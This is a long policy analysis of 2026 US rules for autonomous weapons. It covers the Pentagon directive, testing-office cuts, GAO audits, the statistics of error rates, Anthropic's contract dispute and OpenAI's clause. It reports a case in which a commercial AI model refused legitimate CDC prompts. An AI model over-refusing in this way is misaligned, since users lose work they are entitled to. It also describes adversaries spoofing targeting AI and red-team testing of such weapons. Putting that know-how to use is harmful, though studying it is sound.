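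On December 8 the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. Smith reports that the two chambers seemed to be "on different paths" because the Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Neither chamber had yet passed the final text.

The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Both are much narrower than the Senate committee's framework. Smith's article is mainly about the Space Force and doesn't cover whether the negotiators kept that framework. Unless the framework becomes law, the directive remains the main rule, and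 the Pentagon can rewrite it.

### Would a statute have prevented the recent changes?

If Congress had written the 2023 review into law before July 2025, when Hegseth issued the first of the recent orders, the biggest difference would be that the Barrier Removal Board could not have waived it, because the board's authority covers only "non-statutory requirements". The president could still have ordered an update of the directive, but the Pentagon could not have used the update to abolish the review or add exemptions that the law didn't allow.

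Most of the other changes could have gone ahead even with the statute in place. Hegseth could have let colonels buy small drones, and a brigade unaware of the directive might also have been unaware of the statute. Vendors could have tried to deliver new AI models within 30 days of release. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a "substantially similar" version of an approved weapon counts as approved, so the Pentagon would have had to decide whether a drone with a new model was similar enough.

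The same bill seems not to cover the new targeting doctrine. Its review applies to weapons and to "artificial intelligence capability", a term that could include software at a headquarters, but it exempts systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to exclude that software.

A law requiring officials' approval probably wouldn't have blocked the counter-drone memo either, because the defense secretary could still pressure them to give it. Many of the weapons involved are exempt anyway. Schiff's bill would have made more difference, because it would have required the review for an automatic gun at a base beside a city.

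A statute based on the 2023 text would also have kept the exemptions added that year, and officials would still have decided what "sufficiently robust" meant.

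## Who tests whether a weapon is reliable enough

Officials conducting the senior review can judge a weapon "sufficiently robust" only from test results, whether a directive or a statute requires the review. The military services carry out most of the tests, and a small Pentagon office checks their work. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about two-thirds or more of that office's civilian posts, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027.

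### The testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. In an operational test, troops use a weapon under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the service buying the weapon, which may have spent years on it and badly want it to pass. Each of the director's "action officers" follows particular programs from an oversight list. Under the 2023 directive, the director also helps decide how much retesting a modified weapon gets.

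Hegseth's memo of May 27, 2025 limited the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered the rapid delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight.

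The initial cut was either 66 or 76 percent, depending on the starting figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reorganization in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table of civilian posts adds up to 89 just before the memo, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Members of the House and Senate armed services committees cite a starting figure of 126, also from GAO, in an August letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter doesn't mention the 15 posts that had returned by January. Few of those posts went to the group that covers land weapons, which had 19 posts before the memo and 5 in January.

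The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The watchdog group POGO counts 99 removals, including the Army's new rifle, in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. GAO found that several factors shortened the list, so the staff cuts don't fully explain it. Even with fewer programs, the office had nearly six for each civilian post in June 2025, up from about three before the memo.

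Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the Pentagon had stopped work on the contract with the institute that stored it. They thought these problems made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The officers had an interest in saying this because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but GAO also concluded that the office's capacity had fallen, though it noted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

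Fast-track programs get the least attention. As of February 2026, the oversight list covered 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, which is meant to deliver prototypes or finished weapons within five years. Action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that 18 of 40 programs had entered the route with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. The directive's testing rules apply to autonomous weapons however the Pentagon buys them, but someone outside the program still has to check the tests.

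### The proposed budget

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, down from $336.1 million the year before. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists these figures, gives no reason for the cut, but the cut is consistent with the savings Hegseth announced in 2025. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's total request for research, development and testing rose by 63 percent, to $343.7 billion. The testing office's share of the total would fall from about one dollar in 626 in 2026 to one in 3,060.

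Congress may disagree with the staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office, since it gave the office nearly as much for 2026 as before the cuts. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026), lawmakers also praised the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure" in a nonbinding statement. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which is binding, requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office's director to carry out its legal duties.

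By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A Pentagon official explained that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable for future reports, but it is a poor reason to withdraw old ones, because adversaries have had years to download them.

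Of the five parts of a limit, the cuts weaken the judge but leave the condition unchanged. There is no public evidence that the cuts have let an autonomous weapon pass worse tests. The annual reports would have been an obvious place to look for such evidence.

### GAO's audit of AI safeguards

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026 at the request of a Senate committee, covers the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" guidelines, which are supposed to put its AI ethics principles into practice. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, asking each about one AI project: the five armed services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, but not all were weapons. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported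 378 by February 2026 and probably had more.

The guidelines are six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for measures including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Every respondent had taken at least one step toward oversight. But four reported that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. Six had identified risks in operational use. The four that had not are arguably the greater concern, because they may not have looked for any.

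The gaps exist partly because nobody has to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, called them "a memo" and "not a department instruction" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were also at an early stage, and others lacked help. The council that coordinates this work across the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division that runs the program had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also cites complaints from the survey that the Marine Corps had no Responsible AI tools that worked on classified systems and that the Air Force couldn't see enough of the data and algorithms inside its suppliers' models.

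GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and deal with the division's staffing. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. The Pentagon agreed to both new recommendations by email, but had acted on neither by October 22. Its AI office had already told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization. That office used to report to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who must also approve autonomous weapons before they are developed.

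The audit covered the Responsible AI guidelines, and neither its main findings nor its recommendations concern senior review, so it does not show whether that review works. It is relevant, however, to two things the reviewers must confirm under the 2023 directive: that a weapon with AI follows the ethics principles and that someone will monitor it after fielding. If program offices treat the principles as optional until a weapon reaches the three officials, the officials will have little evidence to examine.

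GAO also noticed a change in what "Responsible AI" means. Under Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, it includes using models without company usage policies that might restrict lawful military applications. This criterion is unrelated to how often a model is wrong.

### An error rate of what?

GAO's survey covered safeguards but not error rates. Anthropic's claim that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons has the same problem as the directive's phrase "sufficiently robust", because somebody has to decide what to count.

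Suppose a drone's software mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one, and recognizes 9 in 10 military vehicles. The drone searches a road that carries 10,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, and attacks everything it identifies as military. It will attack about 10 civilian vehicles and 9 military ones, so more than half of its attacks will be mistakes. On a road with 10 vehicles of each type, the same software would make about one mistake in 900 attacks. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1 percent in both cases.

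A useful standard would therefore limit wrong attacks as a share of all attacks, and specify the surroundings in which the limit applies. It would also have to account for how many attacks the weapon will make. One wrong attack in 1,000 may sound tolerable for a missile that the Navy fires twice a year, but at that rate a fleet of 5,000 drones that each attack once would make five wrong attacks on average.

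### How many tests are enough?

If the Pentagon required fewer than 1 wrong attack in 1,000, how many tests would a weapon have to complete without a mistake to show that it met that standard?

If each trial independently has a chance *p* of a mistake, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly find the *p* at which such a run would be only 5 percent likely, and rule out anything higher with 95 percent confidence. That means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon makes mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

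| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 11 | About 1 in 4 |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The first row gives the number of Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if none of them had hit a friendly aircraft, there were far too few to show that the system was safe. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials if the weapon makes one error, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

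If each trial destroyed a $50,000 drone, 3,000 trials would cost $150 million, more than the Pentagon has requested for the entire testing office. Testers can save most of that by letting the drone choose a target without attacking it, or by showing its software recorded video. But these cheaper trials are often not independent. Three thousand video frames might come from only 30 flights, all passing the same few trucks in the same light. If the software tends to get all the frames from a flight right or all of them wrong, the testers in effect have only 30 trials, and a failure rate of about 1 in 10 is plausible.

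The result also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. A drone that passed in the desert may fail in snow, where vehicles have different outlines and heat signatures. To show the same reliability in desert, snow, forest and city, by day and by night, testers would need 3,000 trials without a failure in each of eight settings, or 24,000 in all. A commander could instead use the drone only in settings where it has passed. That restriction is sensible but hard to keep when the war moves somewhere else, as the Army found when it needed Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds.

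### What an enemy does to the numbers

The calculation assumes that the weapon is as likely to fail in war as in the tests, but an enemy has good reason to make it fail more often.

The drone might always mistake a bus for a missile launcher when a certain pattern of shadows falls across the roof. If this happens once in 10,000 times in ordinary traffic, the drone has a 74 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. The testers would then correctly conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 times in ordinary traffic. But if an enemy discovered the flaw and painted the pattern on buses, the drone would mistake every one of them for a launcher. The testers' estimate would no longer hold, because it depended on the pattern being rare.

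More trials of the same sort don't solve this, because the enemy isn't choosing scenes at random. The trials also stop being independent, because a trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software, and the enemy will repeat it until somebody changes the software.

The directive calls for testing weapons against an adversary who adapts. A team plays the enemy and looks for ways to fool the weapon. These tests are essential, but officials can't use them to calculate how often the weapon will fail in combat. A team that finds nothing in two weeks has shown only that it couldn't fool the weapon in that time. A better test report would state how many people tried, for how long, and how much they knew about the software. Officials could then require, for example, that ten experts with full access fail to cause a mistaken attack in three months. They would also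 need to repeat the test, since a real enemy can capture a drone and take it apart.

This sort of testing depends more on skilled people than on a large number of flights, so the testing office's loss of expertise is especially relevant.

### Better than a person?

Another approach is to require that a weapon make fewer mistakes than a human operator. The Coons–Reed bill would set a similar requirement for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. This standard seems fair, since soldiers make mistakes too.

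But comparing the weapon with human operators doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose that operators attack the wrong vehicle 1 time in 500 and the weapon does so 1 time in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 23,500 trials of each. The operators would also need to be as tired and hurried as in combat, because the weapon would look worse against a rested operator with a clear picture than against one with three seconds to decide.

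The result of comparing an autonomous weapon with a human operator also depends on which operator is chosen. When a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, the operator accepted the software's mistake, so comparing Patriot with and without that operator would have shown no difference in that engagement. A fairer comparison might be with a well-trained crew that has the time and authority to question the software, though that is also the most expensive alternative.

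Even equal error rates wouldn't mean equal danger, because drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once.

### When the model changes every month

All of these figures apply to one version of the software. If a weapon's developer followed the 30-day schedule in Hegseth's January memo, testers would have to complete 100 trials every day without a failure to show that each version's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrived. Even then, the result would cover only one setting.

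Newer models are usually better, and a test of a 2025 model may badly underestimate what a late-2026 model can do. But a new model with a higher average score may still have lost some of the old one's strengths. It may identify more tanks, for example, but fail on a trick that the old model handled correctly. Testing the new model on old scenes can help catch this, unless the developer trained it on them. In that case, a good score may only reflect memorized answers.

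The Pentagon could instead freeze the version that passed testing and update it once a year. Testers would then have time to evaluate each update, but an enemy would also have a year to study each version.

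## Anthropic's limit and its dispute with the Pentagon

The company that trains an AI model can also judge whether the model is reliable enough for a weapon, and it can write a restriction based on that judgment into the contract. Anthropic did this, and in February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to remove the restriction.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he considered today's most capable AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and wrote that such weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

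Amodei's other restriction, on mass surveillance of Americans, is based mainly on values. He called this surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Better AI would strengthen that objection, because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The two arguments overlap a little. Amodei also told Pentagon officials by email that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, according to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Better software could resolve that worry about reliability, but not the objection to surveillance itself.

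### The limit part by part

Anthropic's restriction on weapons is a capability-conditional limit, but it is less developed than the directive.

| Part | The directive since 2023 | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Sufficiently robust", with no error rate | "Reliable enough", with no error rate, plus "proper guardrails" |
| Evidence | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Anthropic's experience of training and testing Claude; no named test |
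| Judge | Three senior officials | Anthropic |
| Exceptions | Listed exemptions and a waiver | None published |
| Revision | The Pentagon can rewrite it but must notify Congress | No stated procedure |

A Pentagon engineer trying to meet Anthropic's condition would not know what to aim for. A single error rate would not have helped much, since the same software can be safe on one road and dangerous on another. But Anthropic could have named a test, such as requiring the model to make fewer mistaken attacks than a well-trained crew while experts try to fool the model.

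Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The research might have produced the missing test, and it would have given Anthropic some of the military evidence it lacks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those evaluations. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is well placed to judge alone whether a model is ready, because Anthropic knows how the model tends to fail and the Pentagon knows what the weapon would face. Anthropic would also earn money by deciding that its model was ready.

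Anthropic may have had an informal procedure for exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon and is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. In a court declaration, he said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. If his account is accurate, Anthropic's limit had something like the directive's waiver, except that the company would grant it.

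The limit's scope is also unclear. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". By that definition, a gun like the Phalanx might not be fully autonomous, because a sailor can stop it, so Anthropic might allow such a gun to use Claude. The contract used a different phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", which doesn't make clear whether such a gun is covered.

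Finally, Anthropic could enforce its limit only through the contract. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if a military unit had connected Claude to a weapon.

### Would a more reliable weapon answer every objection?

Amodei has also argued that a human can refuse an illegal order. If a president ordered troops to fire on peaceful protesters, some of them would probably refuse. A swarm of armed drones would carry out the order, and a more reliable swarm would do so more efficiently.

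A developer could try to train the drones' AI to recognize illegal orders and refuse them. To count as reliable, the AI would then need legal judgment, which is much harder to test than the ability to tell a tank from a bus. If Anthropic decided which orders the AI should refuse, it would have the kind of veto over operations that the Pentagon accuses it of seeking, but if the Pentagon decided, the people giving an illegal order might also control the safeguard against it.

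The argument applies more strongly to some autonomous weapons than to others. With Horowitz's imagined missile, either the commander or the operator could refuse before launch. The danger is greatest when a few people can command a force that used to need thousands. The remedy is a rule about how many people must consent to an attack, and better accuracy can't replace it. Amodei's demand for "guardrails" could include such a rule, but his statement doesn't describe one.

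### The "any lawful use" demand

For over a year, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

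The dispute began that fall in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's policy prohibits it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy memo required the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

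The clause replaces the company's limit with the limits in the law. Since the directive isn't a statute, a use can be lawful without having passed senior review. If the Pentagon loosened its own limits, by adding an exemption to the directive or waiving a review, a company that had signed the clause would have no obvious contractual ground to object.

### The deadline and the designation

Relations worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding,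 and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its technology in the operation.

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused on February 26 and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

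At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal determination Hegseth signed on March 3 was narrower than his post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive interpreted the Pentagon's letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, which left most customers unaffected. The negotiations were not quite over. On March 4, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here."

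### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation made under that law and then set it aside on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose these penalties.

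The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 that this includes a company with good intentions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would block authorized work. The court didn't think such a change required a secret switch, since Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

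Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that he was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the clause. The company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract, tried to expand the relationship, and acted against it only after the refusal. Lin gave more weight to Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance", to Michael's friendly email, and to the government's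 continued interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The majority explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but Lin better explains why Hegseth also tried to stop every defense contractor from dealing with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force, and appeals over both rulings could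 last for years.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Trump's June 2026 memorandum turned part of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. Section 2(c) requires them to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible precaution, because a vendor that could switch off a model during a battle would be dangerous whatever its motives.

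It is less clear whether Section 2(c) rules out a contract term like Anthropic's. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "any lawful use", and a written restriction doesn't disable anything. But an official could argue that a ban on one use "prevents" that use. Breaking Defense and the think tank CFR interpret the memorandum as aimed at companies that restrict how the government uses their AI.

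Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by selling through a larger firm. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year when national security requires them, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense sees these exceptions as a way for the National Security Agency to keep using Mythos. A company whose model the government badly needs could therefore keep its restrictions longer than a company that is easy to replace, though it would depend on a temporary exception.

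### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious. Commanders answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, while nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying something essential to a mission while reserving control over lawful military uses.

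Another argument against company limits is that they are impractical. An officer facing a missile attack can't call a company for permission. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, planners would also have to check which model was allowed for which job, and contractors that combine several models would have to follow the strictest list. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid investigating every possible use of Claude.

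The Pentagon could also point to a case in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there was no evidence of malice, but a similar refusal would be much more serious in combat.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to want a supplier without restrictions, but they don't oblige a company to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The practical argument also applies more to exceptions than to the limit, because an officer can know a fixed ban in advance and has to call the company only if the ban has exceptions.

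Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that is so, Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon might still have refused it on principle, or because its needs could change. But Anthropic wanted a contract term and not just an assurance because those needs could change. "Human involvement" is also a loose standard, which a commander could meet by launching a swarm and leaving it to choose its targets.

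One of the government's arguments in court supports Anthropic's position on reliability. Fortune (2026) reports that at a July hearing, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" and stressed how hard they are for the Pentagon to evaluate. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but if officials can't evaluate a model well enough to rule out hidden faults, they will also struggle to confirm that a weapon running on it is "sufficiently robust". Changing suppliers doesn't solve that problem, because other companies' models are opaque too.

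### Does "not yet" mean "later"?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have a different objection to Anthropic's limit. By saying that the technology isn't ready, the company seems to accept that it will supply such weapons once the technology is ready, and it even offered to help get it there. Once a model passed its tests, a soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order, or Senator Gallego's worry that autonomous weapons make war more tempting, would count for little.

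Anthropic can reply that a claim about reliability should change with the evidence. If the company kept saying "not reliable enough" after good tests showed that the weapons were reliable, it would be giving a false reason for its refusal. By then, autonomous weapons might also make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and refusing to supply them could lead to more deaths.

This is a good defense of the form of the limit. Anthropic also hasn't necessarily promised to supply the weapons, since Amodei treats reliability as necessary but doesn't say it is sufficient. But his other condition, proper guardrails, is even vaguer. If a future Claude passed a demanding reliability test, Anthropic would be under heavy pressure to agree, and it would have no published standard for guardrails to justify waiting. Because Anthropic has stated no procedure for lifting the limit, it could also lift it too early,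 and outsiders would have no test results to use in challenging the decision.

### Erosion, or a limit that held at a price?

Anthropic loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. During the talks, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. It did so after a demand from its customer, and the court mentions no new safety evidence for the concession in its account.

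Anthropic kept its limit on autonomous weapons. Giving it up would have been loosening in the strict sense, because the Pentagon's demand rested on Hegseth's argument about who should decide, not on any finding that Claude had become reliable enough. Lin's order in August and the D.C. Circuit's opinion in September both describe the same two restrictions that Amodei defended in February, so neither suggests that the wording changed. However, they mostly concern events before the break, so they are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sign now. Michael's "very close" email suggests that compromise language existed in March, but it doesn't show which side had moved.

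Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that the dispute could lead to contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

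Anthropic kept its limit but lost most of its influence over the Pentagon's use of AI. While Claude ran on classified networks, the contract forbade the Pentagon to use it in autonomous weapons, even if the company couldn't check compliance. Once the Pentagon replaces Claude, the restriction will no longer affect what the Pentagon builds. Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that he had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns.

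## What other AI companies agreed to, and how company limits have changed

On February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. But its published contract language on weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

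### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract's main paragraph, which first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Under the restriction that follows, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

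The clause therefore forbids a use only if the model is directing a weapon by itself and an existing rule requires human control of that weapon. If three senior officials approve, the 2023 directive lets a military service field the loitering munition that chooses which trucks to attack once an enemy jams its link. After that, it would be hard to find a rule requiring a person to control its choice of truck, so the clause would probably not stop an OpenAI model from making that choice.

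The clause may not apply even before approval. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Pentagon lawyers could argue that this is not the same as "human control". According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, only Pentagon policy, not statute, specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and that policy is vague.

OpenAI's clause still has some value, because a unit that broke a Pentagon rule on human control would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. But Anthropic's restriction applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

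### Does the clause lock in the 2023 directive?

According to OpenAI's post, the current standards would still apply if the government changed them, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". On X, a user asked whether the Pentagon took "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that this was what "we intended". She did not say whether the Pentagon interpreted it the same way.

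Howard and Versweyveld argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that OpenAI is mistaken. When a contract allows "lawful purposes", they write, courts look at the law in force when someone acts, not when the parties signed. In a 1911 case, a couple lost the free lifetime rail passes a railroad had given them in 1871, because Congress had since banned such passes. Parties who want to fix the law as of a certain date use an explicit "freezing clause", and the published text doesn't have one.

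Their conclusion is probably right, but the court cases aren't the best argument for it. Those cases are about new legislation, and an agency can't give up the power to pass laws by contract. But the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and the Pentagon can promise a company that it will be stricter than the policy requires, as it did in its 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

The wording of the contract is better evidence. The sentence with the restriction refers to "Department policy" without giving a date. The next sentence cites the directive as "dtd 25 January 2023", but that sentence is about verification, validation and testing, not human control or senior review. Because the parties dated one reference, a court might well conclude that they left the other undated on purpose.

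If the pending update of the directive let more weapons operate without human control, OpenAI's limit would probably loosen too, even if no one at OpenAI agreed to the change. OpenAI would have a better case for objecting if the Pentagon weakened the tests, though Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence about the tests describes the directive and creates no obligation.

### OpenAI's other safeguards

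OpenAI's main reply to its critics is that it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It also runs its own safety filters, which it can update, and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. OpenAI argues that these measures make its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

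The cloud-only rule is the best of these safeguards, because a new directive wouldn't change it. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't reach a model in a data center. But OpenAI overstates the protection when it says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. A model in the cloud could control targeting software at a headquarters, or a drone swarm with working radio links.

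The filters could catch such uses. But a filter that blocks an officer's lawful request arguably "prevents" use of the system, and the president's June memorandum tells agencies not to allow that.

### The March amendment and the missing contract

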